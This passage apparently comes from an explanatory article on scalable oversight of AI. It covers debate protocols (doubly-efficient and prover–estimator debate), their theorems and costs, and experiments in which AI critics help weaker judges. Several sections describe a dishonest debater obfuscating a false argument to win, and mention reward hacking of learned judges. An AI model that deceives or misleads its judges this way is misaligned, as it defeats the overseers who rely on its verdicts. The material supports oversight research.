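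The developer can do better by choosing which outputs the experts read. With Neyman allocation, about one expert grade in six goes to a flagged output, although the evaluator flags fewer than one output in fifty. This raises τ to 3.5, so about 2,800 expert grades are enough. But about 2,350 of those grades go to outputs that the evaluator passed, and the experts can expect to find only about five unsafe outputs among them, so the estimate would change a lot if they happened to find two or eight.

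### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

Debate is meant to make judging easier. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents learn by debating each other, and each is rewarded for winning.

A judge who can't evaluate a whole answer may still be able to settle one disputed detail. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The reviewing agent claims a function returns the wrong value. The coding agent traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to which version of that library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the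 code.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they take to solve. They prove that with optimal play, a judge with limited time can use debate to answer any question in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can work out with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. When judging directly, the same judge can answer only questions in NP, where the judge can quickly check a "yes" when shown a suitable proof. Each debate needs only one human verdict, but the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge decides the final point correctly.

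"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which agents competed to convince an image classifier that was given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, which cut its error rate by about three quarters.

The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater writes down the result of every step of a computation and the other points to one wrong step. The judge reads that step's number, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. This proof also assumes all-powerful debaters, and each step is a simple logical operation with a definite right answer.

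Real models have limited computing power, and many steps in a contract or a research plan call for human judgment. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate addresses both problems. It treats human judgment as a black box that a computation can query at any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the full computation takes T steps, an honest debater can win using on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults a human only a fixed number of times, however large T is. As before, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The judge and the debaters can also question separate copies of each debater, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

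A second theorem covers human judgments that vary at random, since people don't always give the same answer to the same question. The number of judgments then grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final result is to them. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K points. The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the other debater objects, human raters look at that study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

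The number of human judgments doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be huge. The protocol as written requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 judgments to settle one objection, or about 20 million if K is 1. Raters would also need to be far more consistent than they usually are to justify such precision. The theorem therefore shows how the number of judgments grows, but gives little idea of how many a practical debate would need.

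Both theorems require an argument that a person could check completely, given enough time. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgment very accurately on any question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some questions.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The main objection to debate is the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into smaller claims so that everyone knows one of them is wrong but nobody can find out which.

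Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could be beyond any computer. The dishonest debater divides the possible values of the smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has to say which range does, and can only guess. If the guess is wrong, the dishonest debater's claim about that range is true, and the dishonest debater wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that arguments of this kind also arose naturally in earlier experiments.

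Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring the first debater to write out the complete argument. For the large number, the dishonest debater would have to show every division, which it can't do. But honest debaters have to write everything out too, so a coding agent would need to document every part of its program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

In prover–estimator debate, the first debater, the prover, still splits the claim into smaller ones, but the second, the estimator, only states how likely each of them is to be true. The prover then picks one and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim. A human judges the claim that remains in the last round.

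In the example, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the factor and that each is equally likely, which gives each of the prover's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. The prover hasn't located the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is only ten points off. If it splits that range into ten again, the new estimates will be at most about one point off. The prover's reward depends on how wrong the estimates are, so it gets almost no reward.

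Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computation than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. An honest prover with a suitable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds and ρ measures the argument's sensitivity, not correlation. A prover that answers only a fraction of the questions correctly can expect at most that fraction of 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computation. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly.

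In a suitable argument, the prover can answer the smaller claims, and the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Suppose ten claims are all true. If the conclusion needs only a majority of them, ρ is 2, because at least half would have to be false to overturn it. If it needs all ten, ρ is 10. Each debate needs only one human judgment, but training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With four rounds, that is about 16 debates when ρ is 2 and 10,000 when ρ is 10.

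This condition rules out many mathematical proofs, because every step in them has to hold. The paper suggests checking those with a program such as Lean. When the protocol rejects a correct argument for being too delicate, the developer loses a good answer but doesn't accept a bad one.

Another limitation is the amount of computation the estimator may need. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. For ten claims this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is practical only when each round has very few claims. The first version of the main theorem also defined a delicate argument incorrectly, which the July 2026 version corrects.

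Debate may also fail because it needs two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) raise this objection in *How to Avoid Debate* and show that a judge can sometimes check a single system instead. Their main condition is that the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers behind it are wrong. If that share is 1%, the judge needs on the order of 100 human answers in the most efficient version of the protocol, because random checks will probably find an error if more than 1% are wrong.

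No method of overseeing a stronger system works for every task. If a contract is acceptable only when all 10,000 clauses are right, random checks will usually miss a single bad clause. A second system that points out the bad clause solves this problem, but only if it can find the clause and has an incentive to report it.

### Why the savings don't conflict with the factor of two

Debate reduces the work needed to grade one output, while the factor-of-two theorem limits how many grades an evaluator can replace. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and an expert normally has to check them all to grade it. Estimating a system's pass rate from 200 contracts would then require experts to check 200,000 clauses. If a debate always led to the correct verdict after one clause, they would need to check only 200. But the developer would still need verdicts on 200 contracts, because debate doesn't reduce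 the sampling error in the pass rate. A weaker evaluator that meets the frontier condition could reduce the number of verdicts needed to 100 at best.

The two results also treat errors differently. In the theorem for variable human judgments, a correct claim wins at least 60% of debates and a false one at most 40%. If a developer used a single debate as an AI grade, with p and q both at 0.6, τ would be at most 1.03 for a system with a pass rate of 80%. But the protocol's guarantee holds for each new debate, so repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict lowers the error rate to 1% and raises the limit on τ to about 16.

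A fixed evaluator doesn't improve this way. If it has misunderstood a medical question, asking it again usually gives the same wrong grade.

A debate whose assumptions fail is another error-prone evaluator. If the human judge has a consistent bias, or the honest debater can't find the flaw, repeating the debate won't help. The developer then needs ground truth to measure the errors, and the factor-of-two theorem applies if the debate's verdicts are right no more often than the system is.

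Training debaters is also expensive, because every debate needs at least one human judgment. When Ye and Benton trained on expert grades, their runs used on the order of 100,000 of them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) lists the need for human judgments as a disadvantage of debate compared with games such as Go, where a program can play against itself without a person involved. To solve this, it considers training a model to predict the human judge's decisions. The debaters would then train against a fixed evaluator, with the risk of reward hacking described earlier.

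### What experiments with critics have found

The proofs show what debate could achieve under ideal conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps actual models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so they could check every verdict against tests or a known solution.

In each trial, a stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The critic was free to agree, so neither side had to defend an answer it considered wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was "consultancy", in which the judge heard only from the proposer.

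The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge checked the solution itself instead of relying on what the other models said.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself (consultancy, debate) |
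|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

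The last two changes were not statistically significant. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, so its critiques could not improve the judge's accuracy. These judges also checked less of the work themselves when they had a critic. The first gain in the table depends partly on the prompt's wording, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

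*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports the same split on the same kinds of task, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent evidence. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation for the split as a hypothesis because they have only five pairings.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. Suppose a critic raised specificity in the running example from 0.7 to 0.8 and left sensitivity at 0.9. The error ratio ε would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, and the limit on τ would rise from 1.51 to 1.75. In the safety example, catching 90% of unsafe outputs instead of 80% would raise the limit from 1.5 to 1.7. These are useful gains, but the developer would still need more than half of the ground-truth grades.

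Larger savings are possible when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The debaters solved 60 to 74% of the tasks but were right 76 to 91% of the time when they checked solutions. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critique came within three points of the critic's macro-F1. If a judge also matched the critic's accuracy, ε would be about 0.6 at the lower ends of these ranges and 0.35 at the upper ends. The general limit of 2/ε would then be 3.3 or 5.8. With equal sensitivity and specificity, the actual limit on τ would be about 1.4 or 2.6. These figures are rough because the ends of the two ranges may not belong to the same model.

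Most of the benefit came from a single critique. Leaving out the later rounds of argument changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant used more computation but added no independent check, and it didn't give the same benefit. A developer grading finished outputs could therefore save money by asking for one critique instead of a full debate. The extra rounds might still help in training, which the experiment didn't test.

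Other results vary with what the judge can see. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and co-authors in which debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Much of that benefit probably came from the debaters quoting the text. Also in 2024, Kenton and co-authors found smaller gains on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information.

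Model-written critiques also helped people find flaws in summaries and in code in two earlier studies that Elasky and colleagues cite, although the critics sometimes invented problems. One of these studies, by Saunders and co-authors (2022), found that larger models are better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise. A stronger critic may therefore not be enough to keep up with a stronger system.

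Engels and co-authors (2025) compared debate with three other oversight games, including ones in which the overseer had to detect deception or hidden faults. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength between the overseer and the system. But in all four games, success became less likely as the system got stronger.

None of this shows how debate would work against a system trained to win by misleading the judge. The debaters in the 2026 experiment could say what they thought was correct and weren't trained on the judge's verdicts. The experiment also used AI judges and tasks with checkable answers. For contracts or research plans, a developer would need enough ground-truth grades to tell whether the critic recognises bad work better than the judge does.
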